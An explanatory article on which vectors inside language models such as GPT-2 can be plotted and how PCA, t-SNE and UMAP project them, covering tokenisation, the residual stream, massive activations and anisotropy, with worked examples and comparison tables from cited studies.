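# Visualising token embeddings and hidden states in language models

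## Which vectors inside a language model can be plotted?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, word fragments or symbols that the model handles as single units. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, and the network represents each one by a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers. The network changes these numbers in twelve rounds of processing and computes its prediction from their final values.

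People can't interpret a vector of 768 numbers by looking at it, so researchers reduce thousands of these vectors to two coordinates each and see which ones fall together on a scatter plot. They hope to learn which tokens the model treats alike, at what depth the surrounding words begin to change a token's vector, and whether the different components of the network produce recognisably different output. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, also want to work out from directions, clusters and curved surfaces how models generalise and reason, which is ambitious for a two-dimensional plot. Plots can also reveal oddities worth investigating. The blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* began when someone in a seminar audience asked about a strange tuft at the top of a plot.

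A language model produces dozens of vectors for every token, so readers need to know which ones a plot shows before they can interpret it. GPT-2 small is a convenient example because anyone can download it and much larger models share its basic design.

### From text to the first vector

In a notebook from Calvin University, GPT-2's tokeniser splits the unfinished sentence "This weekend I plan to" into five tokens with the IDs 770, 5041, 314, 1410 and 284. The notebook runs DistilGPT-2, a smaller model with the same vocabulary. Each ID is only a row number in a table.

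GPT-2's tokeniser treats the space before a word as part of the token. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" has the ID 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space. The Calvin notebook sets the tokeniser to add a space before the first word, so its 770 stands for " This". Without the space the ID is 1212, as in the step-by-step tutorial *Deep Dive Into GPT-2*. The two versions are separate points in a plot of the vocabulary.

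The network next looks up each ID in a table of 50,257 rows and 768 columns, one row per vocabulary entry. The values in this table are set during training and account for almost a third of the model's 124 million parameters. Each row is a *token embedding*. Row 284 is the vector for " to" wherever that token appears in any text.

Word order has played no part so far. GPT-2 brings it in through a second learned table, with 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, one for each place in the longest text that the model accepts. These rows are the *position embeddings*. The network adds the two rows entry by entry. Counting places from 0, the vector for " to" becomes:

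x = token row 284 + position row 4

Not every model adds a position vector; LLaMA, for one, rotates certain vectors inside its attention components instead, a method called rotary position encoding.

The effect of the addition is easy to see when a word occurs twice. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* uses the phrase "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" and lists, for each token, the ten vocabulary entries whose rows best match its vector. Before the addition, the two occurrences of " my" have identical lists. Afterwards, the fragment " mathemat" has replaced " I" in both lists, and the two lists are ordered differently. The change is small, but a plot of these sums would show two points for " my" where a plot of token embeddings shows one.

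### Through the blocks to a prediction

The sum enters the first of twelve blocks. Each block contains attention and an MLP (a small feed-forward network). A normalisation step before each of these brings the vector's numbers to a standard scale.

Attention is where tokens exchange information. As Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, describe it, the network derives three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. GPT-2 small does this twelve times in parallel in each block, in twelve "heads" that work with vectors of 64 numbers. The MLP then processes each token's vector on its own, without reference to the others. (*Transformer Explainer* is also an interactive website that runs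 GPT-2 in the browser, so a reader can follow the same path with a sentence of their own.)

Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If h is the vector on entering the block, then

a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = a + MLP(Norm(a))

where the attention term also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. *Deep Dive Into GPT-2* prints the actual values for the sentence "This is an example sentence". The first of the 768 numbers for "This" is 0.0065 on entering the first block, 0.6158 after attention and 1.1035 after the MLP. So attention added about 0.61 to that entry and the MLP about 0.49, and the other entries changed in the same manner.

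A *hidden state* is the vector for one token at one layer, once the model has mixed in information from other tokens. The *residual stream* is the running sum to which all the components add. Much of the research on model internals now uses this description of the network, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University site, points out that every term in the sum depends non-linearly on the terms before it. Changing the vector at layer 5 therefore does not simply make the same change to the vector at layer 10. A direction found at one layer may not keep its meaning at the next, although people tend to assume it does because the stream is a sum and they think of it as linear. Whether two layers can share one set of axes has to be checked in each case.

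The network normalises the output of the twelfth block one last time to produce the *final hidden state*. It multiplies this vector by the *unembedding matrix* to get one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens. Each logit is the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's row of the matrix. GPT-2 uses its token embedding table as the unembedding matrix. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

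For "This weekend I plan to", Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* gives next-token probabilities of 5.8% for " go", 5.3% for " take", 3.9% for " attend" and 3.6% for " visit". The ten most likely tokens total only about 32%, because many different words can follow. After "To be or not to", " be" alone has a probability of 96%. To write longer text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the network again.

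The network computes scores for the next token at all five positions in the sentence. The scores at " weekend", for example, are for tokens that might follow "This weekend". The five tokens therefore give five final hidden states. All five can be plotted, although only the last is used to continue the text.

### The capture points

Software can copy the vector at any of these stages. TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying model internals, does this with "hooks". TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes them as named positions in the network that pass their input through unchanged while a researcher's code records it. The table lists the stages in order with the library's short labels, most of which come from TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*.

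| Point on the path | What the vector contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in the token table | Token embedding, without position | embed |
| Lookup in the position table | Position embedding, without the token | pos_embed |
| Entry to the first block | Sum of the two | resid_pre |
| After the normalisation before attention | Rescaled copy of the residual stream | normalized |
| Output of attention | What attention is about to add | attn_out |
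| After that addition | Residual stream in mid-block | resid_mid |
| After the normalisation before the MLP | Rescaled copy of the residual stream | normalized |
| Output of the MLP | What the MLP is about to add | mlp_out |
| After that addition | Residual stream at the end of the block | resid_post |
| After the final normalisation | Final hidden state | ln_final |

The six rows from the first normalisation to the end of the block recur in every block and are the points that Ning and colleagues record. Twelve blocks give 72 vectors per token, and the remaining four rows bring the total to 76. All have 768 entries, so any mixture of them can be plotted together. Such a plot may still mislead, because attn_out is a single contribution while resid_post is an accumulated total, and the two can differ greatly in length. The queries, keys and values inside the heads can also be captured, but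 they have only 64 entries each and need separate plots.

Many plots start from a coarser selection of vectors. For GPT-2 small, Hugging Face's software returns thirteen vectors per token, one for the input to the first layer and one for each of the twelve layers. Only the thirteenth has been through the final normalisation. A plot labelled "last layer" can therefore show vectors from before or after that step, depending on the software used.

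### Two senses of "before prediction"

People sometimes speak of plotting a model's vectors "before prediction", which could refer to either of two rows in the table. They may mean the token embedding, which is the vector before the model has processed anything, or the final hidden state, which is the vector immediately before the model scores the next token.

The token embedding and final hidden state of the same token can match very different words. Calvin University compared both DistilGPT-2 vectors for " to", the last token of the example sentence, with the whole vocabulary. The token embedding, which describes the token already in the text, best matched the spellings " to", "to", " To" and "To", followed by the prepositions " for" and " in". The final hidden state, which describes what is likely to come next, best matched " go", " take", " spend", " make" and " do".

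Clusters therefore mean different things in the two kinds of plot. If " to" and " for" lie close together among the token embeddings, the model begins its computation with similar vectors for the two words. Final hidden states lie close together when the model predicts similar continuations at two places in a text, though the tokens at those places may be unrelated.

### Every token, or a sample of texts

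Token embeddings are convenient to plot because a model has a finite list of them. A complete plot of GPT-2's table has 50,257 points. *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* makes the same observation about BERT, which has about 30,000 vocabulary entries, and adds that vectors from later stages can only be sampled.

Once GPT-2 has added the position embedding, there are about 51 million possible vectors (50,257 tokens times 1,024 positions), which is still few enough to compute. After the first attention step, each vector can depend on all the tokens before it, and there are more than 10²³ sequences of just five tokens, too many to compute. So a researcher chooses some texts, runs them through the model and plots the resulting vectors. For GPT-2, Ning and colleagues used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each, or about 131,000 token positions at every capture point. (They give the model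 as GPT-2 Large but number its blocks from 0 to 11, which matches GPT-2 small.) Their passages came from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. In such books "cell" seldom means a telephone, so a plot of the word's hidden states would have no region for that meaning, whatever the model had learned about it.

The whole vocabulary can also be plotted at later layers. Ning and colleagues do this by feeding in each token alone, as a text of length one, so that every entry gets exactly one vector at every capture point. However, each vector then belongs to a token at the very start of a text. They found that hidden states at this position are abnormally long in both GPT-2 and LLaMA, so the plot shows the whole vocabulary in an unusual situation.

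The context that a hidden state can reflect also depends on the type of model. GPT-2 is *causal*, meaning that a hidden state depends only on the token at its position and those before it. BERT is *bidirectional*. *LLMs Intro* (Graham, 2026) explains that it is trained to restore words masked out of a text, using the words on both sides. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model separates river banks from financial banks by plotting the vector for " bank" in "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was bankrupt". In GPT-2 the two vectors are identical at all twelve layers, because the sentences differ only after " bank". In BERT they can differ from the first block onwards. With a causal model, the researcher needs sentences in which the words that distinguish the meanings come before " bank", or else has to plot a later token.

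BERT uses its final hidden state at a masked position to predict the missing token, whereas GPT-2 uses its final hidden state to predict the next one.

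## How do PCA, t-SNE and UMAP reduce a vector to two coordinates?

Vectors copied from GPT-2 small form a table with one row per token and 768 columns. A projection turns each row into two coordinates. Papers on projection usually call the result an "embedding", but "layout" avoids confusion with token embeddings.

Projecting vectors onto two dimensions always loses information. For example, at most three points on a flat page can all be equally far from one another, but in a space of 768 dimensions, 769 points can. PCA keeps the two directions in which the vectors vary most. t-SNE and UMAP keep near neighbours together but distort long distances.

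### PCA

Principal component analysis is more than a century old, but the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues could find is from a 1960 paper on the shells of 48 turtles (*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, 2025).

The calculation begins with centring: the software subtracts the mean vector x̄ from every vector, so that the cloud of points lies around zero. It then computes the covariance matrix

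C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

For GPT-2 small, C has 768 rows and 768 columns. The diagonal contains the variance of each of the 768 vector entries, and every other cell measures how much two entries rise and fall together.

From C one can get the variance of the data along any direction. For a direction v of length 1, it is vᵀCv. The direction with the greatest variance is an eigenvector of C, meaning a direction that C stretches without turning: Cv = λv. The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on through all 768. A plot uses only the first two:

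z₁ = v₁ · (x − x̄)

z₂ = v₂ · (x − x̄)

The *explained variance* of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Authors often print it on the axes, as in "PC1 (13%)".

A two-dimensional PCA plot can hide the difference between two groups even when its components explain most of the variance. Suppose eight points in three dimensions are split equally between groups A and B. The first coordinate is 1 or 9 and the second is 3 or 7, and each group contains all four combinations. The third coordinate is 6 throughout group A and 4 throughout group B. Subtracting the mean, (5, 5, 5), leaves coordinates of ±4, ±2 and ±1. The covariance matrix has 16, 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal components are the three original axes, with explained variances of 76%, 19% and 5%.

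The PCA plot of these eight points shows four dots, each a point from A lying exactly on top of a point from B. The plot accounts for 95% of the variance, but the groups differ only in the 5% it leaves out. Plotting the first component against the third would separate them completely. Explained variance measures spread, and the distinction a researcher cares about may account for very little of that spread.

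The same thing happens with real data. When de Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to 3,450 human genotypes, one set of people overlapped with others on the first two components but separated from them on the third.

PCA layouts are the easiest of the three to interpret. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the original entries, so a researcher can look up the weights and place new vectors on the same axes later. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so two programs may produce mirror images of the same plot. Two points are never further apart in the layout than in the full space, so a wide gap on the plot is a real gap. But points that touch on the plot may be far apart along the 766 components not plotted, which makes nearest neighbours the least reliable thing to read from it. The size of a cluster shows its true spread along the two plotted components, as long as both axes have the same scale.

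### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) to keep similar points together where a linear method can't. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities, once in the full space and once in the layout, then moves the layout points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

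In the full space, the probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every point k other than i. This amounts to centring a bell curve on point i and giving each other point a share in proportion to the height of the curve at its distance. Close points get large shares and distant ones get almost nothing.

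The width of the bell curve, σᵢ, is the point's *bandwidth*, and it differs from point to point. The user chooses a single number, the *perplexity*, and the software searches for the bandwidth that produces it at each point:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the shares. If 30 points had equal shares and the rest had none, the perplexity would be 30, so it works as an effective number of neighbours. (A related quantity with the same name measures how well a language model predicts text.)

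Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity. Much larger values can help with bigger datasets. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that a perplexity of about 1% of the sample size kept more of the medium-scale structure in gene-expression data. For GPT-2's whole vocabulary, that would be about 500. Small samples need lower values, since a perplexity of 30 makes no sense for 20 words.

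The next step makes the probabilities symmetric:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Averaging the two directions also ensures that every point has some influence on the layout. Otherwise, an outlier could sit almost anywhere without penalty.

For the layout points y, t-SNE uses a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points. This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the "t" in the name. It has a heavy tail, which means that it falls towards zero much more slowly than a bell curve.

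The heavy tail addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. A point in a high-dimensional space can have many others at a moderate distance, more than can fit at that distance on a flat page. The older method used a bell curve in both spaces, and the many weak pulls from these points crushed everything together in the middle. The heavy-tailed curve lets the moderately distant points lie further out.

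In a rough calculation that leaves out the two denominators, a pair of points one bandwidth apart in the full space gets the same weight as a pair 0.8 apart in the layout. Pairs two, three and four bandwidths apart correspond to layout distances of 2.5, 9.4 and 55. Modest gaps in the data can therefore become wide empty spaces in the plot.

The quantity that t-SNE minimises is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions:

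KL = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The loss weights each pair's term by pᵢⱼ, so placing true neighbours far apart, where p is large, raises it much more than placing non-neighbours side by side. The second error raises the loss only because the q values must add up to 1, so any probability given to non-neighbours is lost to true neighbours.

To reduce the divergence, the software repeatedly moves each point a small step against the gradient

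4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, split this sum into two forces. The terms with p pull point i towards point j, and nearly all of the pull comes from close neighbours because p is tiny for everything else. The terms with q push the two apart, and every point in the layout contributes to the push. The points settle where the forces balance. (Li and Mossel also prove that for some datasets the best possible balance puts nearly all the points in almost the same place.)

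Most programs begin by multiplying the attractive force by a constant, a phase called *early exaggeration*. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and Li and Mossel give 12 as the usual factor today. Similar points contract into tight clusters with empty space between them, so the clusters can move past one another into a better arrangement. The factor returns to 1 for the remaining steps.

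In the original experiments, t-SNE separated 6,000 images of handwritten digits almost perfectly into the ten digits without using the labels, which only coloured the points in the plot. Sammon mapping, an older distance-based method, partly separated only three of the digits. In a second dataset, with ten photographs of each of 40 people, t-SNE split some people's photographs into two clusters, usually because the person had turned their head, changed expression or put on glasses. The clusters depend on whatever makes the vectors close, which may not be the category the researcher has in mind.

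A t-SNE layout is good evidence mainly about which points are neighbours. Points that lie close together were probably close in the full space, but the distance between two separate clusters is a poor guide to how different they are. The axes have no meaning because the calculation depends only on distances between layout points, so rotating or mirroring the picture doesn't change its score.

Cluster size is also uninformative, because t-SNE adapts its bandwidths to each cluster's spread. Suppose one cluster is ten times as spread out as another but otherwise identical, and both lie far from everything else. The search for the right perplexity gives points in the wider cluster bandwidths ten times as large. The factor of ten cancels in the formula for p, so t-SNE receives the same input for both clusters.

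### UMAP

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives uniform manifold approximation and projection from algebraic topology, but the computation is much easier to follow than the derivation. It builds a network of neighbours in the full space, then arranges that network in two dimensions.

The software finds the k nearest neighbours of every point, where k is the setting *n_neighbors*. It gives the link from point i to its neighbour j the weight

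a(i→j) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d is the distance and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has weight 1. The software chooses σᵢ so that the weights from each point add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for the default k of 15 neighbours. As in t-SNE, the scale adapts to each point's surroundings. Links to points outside the k nearest have weight zero.

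Point j may be among i's nearest neighbours when i is not among j's, and even if both links exist they can have different weights. UMAP merges the two weights a and b into one:

μᵢⱼ = a + b − ab

This is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6.

In the layout, the similarity of two points at a distance r is νᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + αr^(2β)), another heavy-tailed curve. The setting *min_dist* determines α and β. The published objective is a cross-entropy, which apart from a constant is

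−Σᵢⱼ [μᵢⱼ log νᵢⱼ + (1 − μᵢⱼ) log(1 − νᵢⱼ)]

The first term is small if linked points lie close together. The second is small if unlinked points lie far apart.

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.3 billion pairs of tokens, nearly all of them unlinked, and computing the second term for all of them would be slow, so UMAP uses *negative sampling*. It picks a link at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and pulls the two points it connects together. It then picks a few points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from each of them.

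UMAP's two main settings are *n_neighbors* and *min_dist*. *n_neighbors* sets the scale of the structure UMAP captures. Small values bring out fine detail but tend to break the layout into many pieces. Raising the setting shows more of the broad shape and blurs the detail. McInnes and colleagues warn that small values make even points scattered at random through a cube appear to have structure. *min_dist* controls how tightly the points may pack on the page, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic.

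Negative sampling turned out to do more than save time. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the average effect of the random steps and found that they minimise a different objective from the published one. In the published objective the repulsion between two points has the weight 1 − μᵢⱼ, which is 1 for almost every pair. The sampling replaces this weight with

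(dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n

where dᵢ is the sum of the weights of point i's links, m is the number of random points per link and n is the number of points in the dataset. For GPT-2's vocabulary at the default settings, the repulsion weight comes to about 0.0004.

With so little repulsion, the best layout similarity for a linked pair is close to 1 whatever the link's weight μ. It is about 0.996 for μ = 0.1 and 0.9996 for μ = 1, so the graded weights in effect record only which points are neighbours.

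Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene-expression data from a worm by reversing the weights, so that the most distant of each point's 30 neighbours had the strongest link. The layout looked much the same, and they thought it might even be slightly better. They also gave UMAP 1,000 two-dimensional points in a broad ring and started the layout from the points' original positions. UMAP thinned the ring almost to a line. A layout with all the points infinitely far apart would have scored better on UMAP's published objective than this one.

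Damrich and Hamprecht's result explains why UMAP plots often contain thin strands. In the worm data, one type of cell formed a strand in the UMAP layout, although its points had clear width in a PCA plot. The result does not explain why UMAP's layouts are useful, but they tentatively suggest that sampling keeps the total attraction and repulsion similar in size.

In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) varied t-SNE's exaggeration factor, which scales the attraction between neighbouring points, and kept it on throughout the optimisation. Stronger attraction showed continuous structure better, while stronger repulsion gave more distinct clusters and preserved more neighbours. UMAP's layouts matched those of t-SNE with increased attraction, so the two methods are more similar than their derivations suggest.

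A UMAP layout therefore supports similar conclusions. Points that lie together were probably linked in the neighbour network, but their exact spacing is a poor measure of how similar they were. Distances between clusters are unreliable, and the axes have no meaning. The tightness of a cluster depends on *min_dist* and on the weak repulsion. Damrich and Hamprecht also cite earlier work in which UMAP spread out dense regions and shrank sparse ones.

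### Starting positions and random seeds

PCA has an exact solution, so running it twice on the same data gives the same layout, apart from possible mirror images. t-SNE and UMAP start from an initial layout and adjust it step by step until small moves no longer improve it. Many layouts meet this condition, and which one the software reaches depends on the initial layout.

The original t-SNE started from a tiny random cloud of points. Kobak and Berens found that the overall arrangement of clusters then often depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's sequence of random choices. Starting from the PCA layout instead preserved much more of the large-scale structure, and the final layouts fitted the t-SNE objective just as well. They argue that a random start also imposes a structure on the result, as critics worry a PCA start does, and that the random structure is arbitrary.

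UMAP normally starts from a *spectral layout*, which it computes from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the neighbour network. This starting layout seems to explain much of UMAP's advantage over t-SNE in capturing global structure. McInnes and colleagues argued for that advantage, and for some years it was a common reason to prefer UMAP. According to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024), the two methods perform similarly when they start from the same layout, and most t-SNE programs now start from PCA.

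Even with a fixed starting layout, UMAP plots vary between runs because the neighbour search and the negative sampling both involve chance. Fixing the seed makes a plot repeatable, but not more accurate than a plot from another seed. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running t-SNE several times and keeping the best result. That is reasonable if the best result is the one with the lowest value of the objective, but a plot chosen because it shows the clusters the researcher hoped for is not evidence for those clusters.

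### A comparison on four datasets

De Bodt and colleagues ran six methods on four datasets and measured how much of the original structure each method preserved. The dataset closest to this report's subject contains 485,859 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each turned by a language model into a vector of 768 numbers. Two others contain gene-expression measurements, one from 23,822 mouse brain cells and the other from 20,272 cells of lab-grown brain tissue. The fourth is the set of human genotypes.

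The first number in each cell below is neighbour preservation, the share of a point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest in the layout. The second is the correlation between distances in the full space and distances in the layout. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) positions the points so that all the distances between them match the originals as closely as possible.

| Dataset | PCA | MDS | t-SNE | UMAP |
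|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.00 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.63 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.23 |
| Mouse brain cells | 0.02 / 0.92 | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.53 |
| Lab-grown brain tissue | 0.02 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.21 / 0.64 |
| Human genotypes | 0.04 / 0.83 | 0.04 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.46 |

t-SNE preserved the most neighbours on every dataset, and PCA and MDS preserved overall distances best. The two methods left out of the table, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, don't change either result.

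In the Wikipedia row, t-SNE, the best method for preserving neighbours, kept on average fewer than three of each paragraph's ten nearest neighbours, and UMAP kept fewer than one. This is still thousands of times better than chance with so many points. Both layouts also showed sensible topic clusters, such as video games and mathematics, so broad groupings can survive even when most individual neighbours are lost. But this is a concern for anyone who studies individual points in a plot of language model vectors, because the points beside them are mostly not their nearest neighbours in the original space.

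PCA did badly on these vectors by both measures. Its first two components explained only 6.6% of the variance. A low percentage doesn't always mean a poor layout. For the genotypes, the first two components explained even less, 5.8%, but the distance correlation was 0.83. MDS had the best distance correlation on the Wikipedia data but still produced a shapeless cloud, because nearly all the distances in that dataset are similar and there was little pattern to reproduce.

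The lab-grown tissue shows a weakness of t-SNE and UMAP that the scores don't reflect. Its cells came from successive stages of development and should form a continuous path, but t-SNE and UMAP broke the path into clusters. Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, which suit continuous data better, showed it clearly. t-SNE and UMAP could also split word vectors that vary gradually into clusters.

De Bodt and colleagues used the default settings for nearly everything, so careful tuning might change some of the figures. The Wikipedia vectors represent whole paragraphs, so token embeddings or hidden states could behave differently.

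### Axes that the analyst chooses

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP work without labels. A researcher who has a distinction in mind can build an axis for it instead. The simplest way is to subtract the mean vector of one group from that of the other and project every point onto the difference. In the eight-point example, this direction is the third coordinate, and projecting onto it completely separates the groups that PCA placed on top of each other.

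Linear discriminant analysis is a more refined version that finds directions in which the group means lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group. With two groups it yields only one axis, so the plot needs another for its second, such as the first principal component. De Bodt and colleagues trace scatter plots of this kind to 1948, before the earliest PCA plot they could find.

Such a plot keeps the advantages of a linear projection, since its axes have a definite meaning and new vectors can be added to it. However, it shows the difference the analyst chose to look for, which may be a minor feature of the data. It can also show a difference that isn't there. With 768 dimensions and 700 vectors, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the analyst assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A clean split is therefore informative only for vectors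 that were not used to choose the axis.

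## Which choices made before projection change the picture?

Before projecting a model's vectors, researchers usually leave some out, rescale or average the rest, and choose how to measure distance. Each of these steps discards information, but a plot made without any of them may show little more than a few outliers.

### A few very long vectors

Suppose a dataset contains 100 vectors of length 1, pointing in all directions, and one vector of length 100. The squared lengths add up to 100 × 1² + 100² = 10,100, and the long vector contributes 10,000 of this, or 99%. Without centring, the first PCA axis is the one that captures as much of this sum as possible, so it points almost exactly along the long vector. Centring hardly helps, because the mean lies only about a hundredth of the way from the origin to the outlier, and the first component still has about 99% of the variance. On the plot,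 one point lies far out and the other 100 shrink to a dot, or to a thin line if the software stretches the second axis.

Language models produce such vectors routinely. Ning and colleagues measured vector lengths in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, using the PG-19 books and the six capture points per block described earlier. For LLaMA they used 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, each beginning with the start-of-text marker that the model expects. They averaged the lengths over the middle blocks, defined as blocks 2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMA. In both models, the vectors at the first position were far longer than those at any other position.

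The marker does not explain LLaMA's spike. When Ning and colleagues gave the model each vocabulary token on its own, the great majority also developed very long vectors. First-token vectors had ordinary lengths in the first few blocks, became very long in the middle and shrank again near the end. Vectors at all other positions grew gradually longer with depth, jumped in length in the last block and shrank after the final normalisation.

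The GPT-2 results probably describe GPT-2 small, although the paper labels the model GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks, so blocks 2 to 8 would fall in its first quarter, not its middle. The blog version by Ning and colleagues has the same label and block numbers.

### Where the length comes from

The extra length comes from a few of the vector's entries, whose extreme values researchers call *massive activations*. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a direction that the MLP in an early block strongly amplifies. The large values stay in the residual stream until a late block adds values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 blocks, the seventh block introduces them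 and the last two cancel them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger to a single entry of the amplifying MLP's input vector.

When Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the entries developed massive activations in each model. They rarely did so at later positions. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these activations can reach hundreds or thousands of times those of other tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves the general case of the arithmetic above, that a first-token vector much longer than the rest makes one direction dominate the whole set.

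A model's design affects how large the values in its hidden states become. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest single entry in a baseline model was 17,536, at the first token in layer 8, compared with 378 in a version with gated attention, which can scale down what attention adds. Sun and colleagues cut the largest value in their own model from 3,818 to 520 by normalising each component's output as well as its input, and the model predicted text slightly better. Researchers should therefore measure the lengths of a new model's vectors before projecting them.

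### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Even without outliers, a model's vectors may all point in similar directions, a property called *anisotropy*. Researchers usually measure it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Kawin Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that any two words in GPT-2's final layer have a cosine close to 1. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) asked which dimensions cause this. They averaged each dimension's term in the sum above over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's final layer the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of it.

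When they deleted those three dimensions and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones. In BERT's eleventh layer, the figure was only 5% after deleting a single dimension. Euclidean distance had the same weakness. But at GPT-2's embedding layer the deletion made almost no difference, so the problem mainly affects plots of later hidden states.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set the dominant dimensions to zero inside the model, and GPT-2's predictions barely changed. The dimensions that determine which points lie close together on a plot may therefore contribute very little to the model's predictions. In all four models they tested, these dimensions had unusual values at the first position, at full stops or at both, which is consistent with later work on massive activations.

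More recent models have similar geometry, though it varies widely. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared sentence vectors from 19 models. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. Qwen2.5-7B also had its variance concentrated in a few directions, but most models trained specifically to compare sentences did not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next of six recent models.

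The average cosine does not distinguish between two situations. In the first, suppose every vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 1, and the individual vectors point in unrelated directions. Random pairs then have a cosine of about 100/101, or 0.99, although the differences between the vectors spread evenly over the space. Subtracting the mean lowers the typical cosine to about zero. In the second, the differences themselves lie along a few directions, and subtracting the mean does not change this.

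Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured both properties in 21 models. Six of them show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | PCA components needed for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
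| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but two PCA axes would show only a tiny part of the variance in OPT and nearly all of it in Qwen. The Qwen plot could still miss the distinction a researcher wants to see. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the language of a text and found that the information about language lay largely outside the dominant components. First tokens may account for some of this concentration of variance in Qwen. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Qwen3-8B, and a few first-token vectors with such activations in a sample would be enough to produce it.

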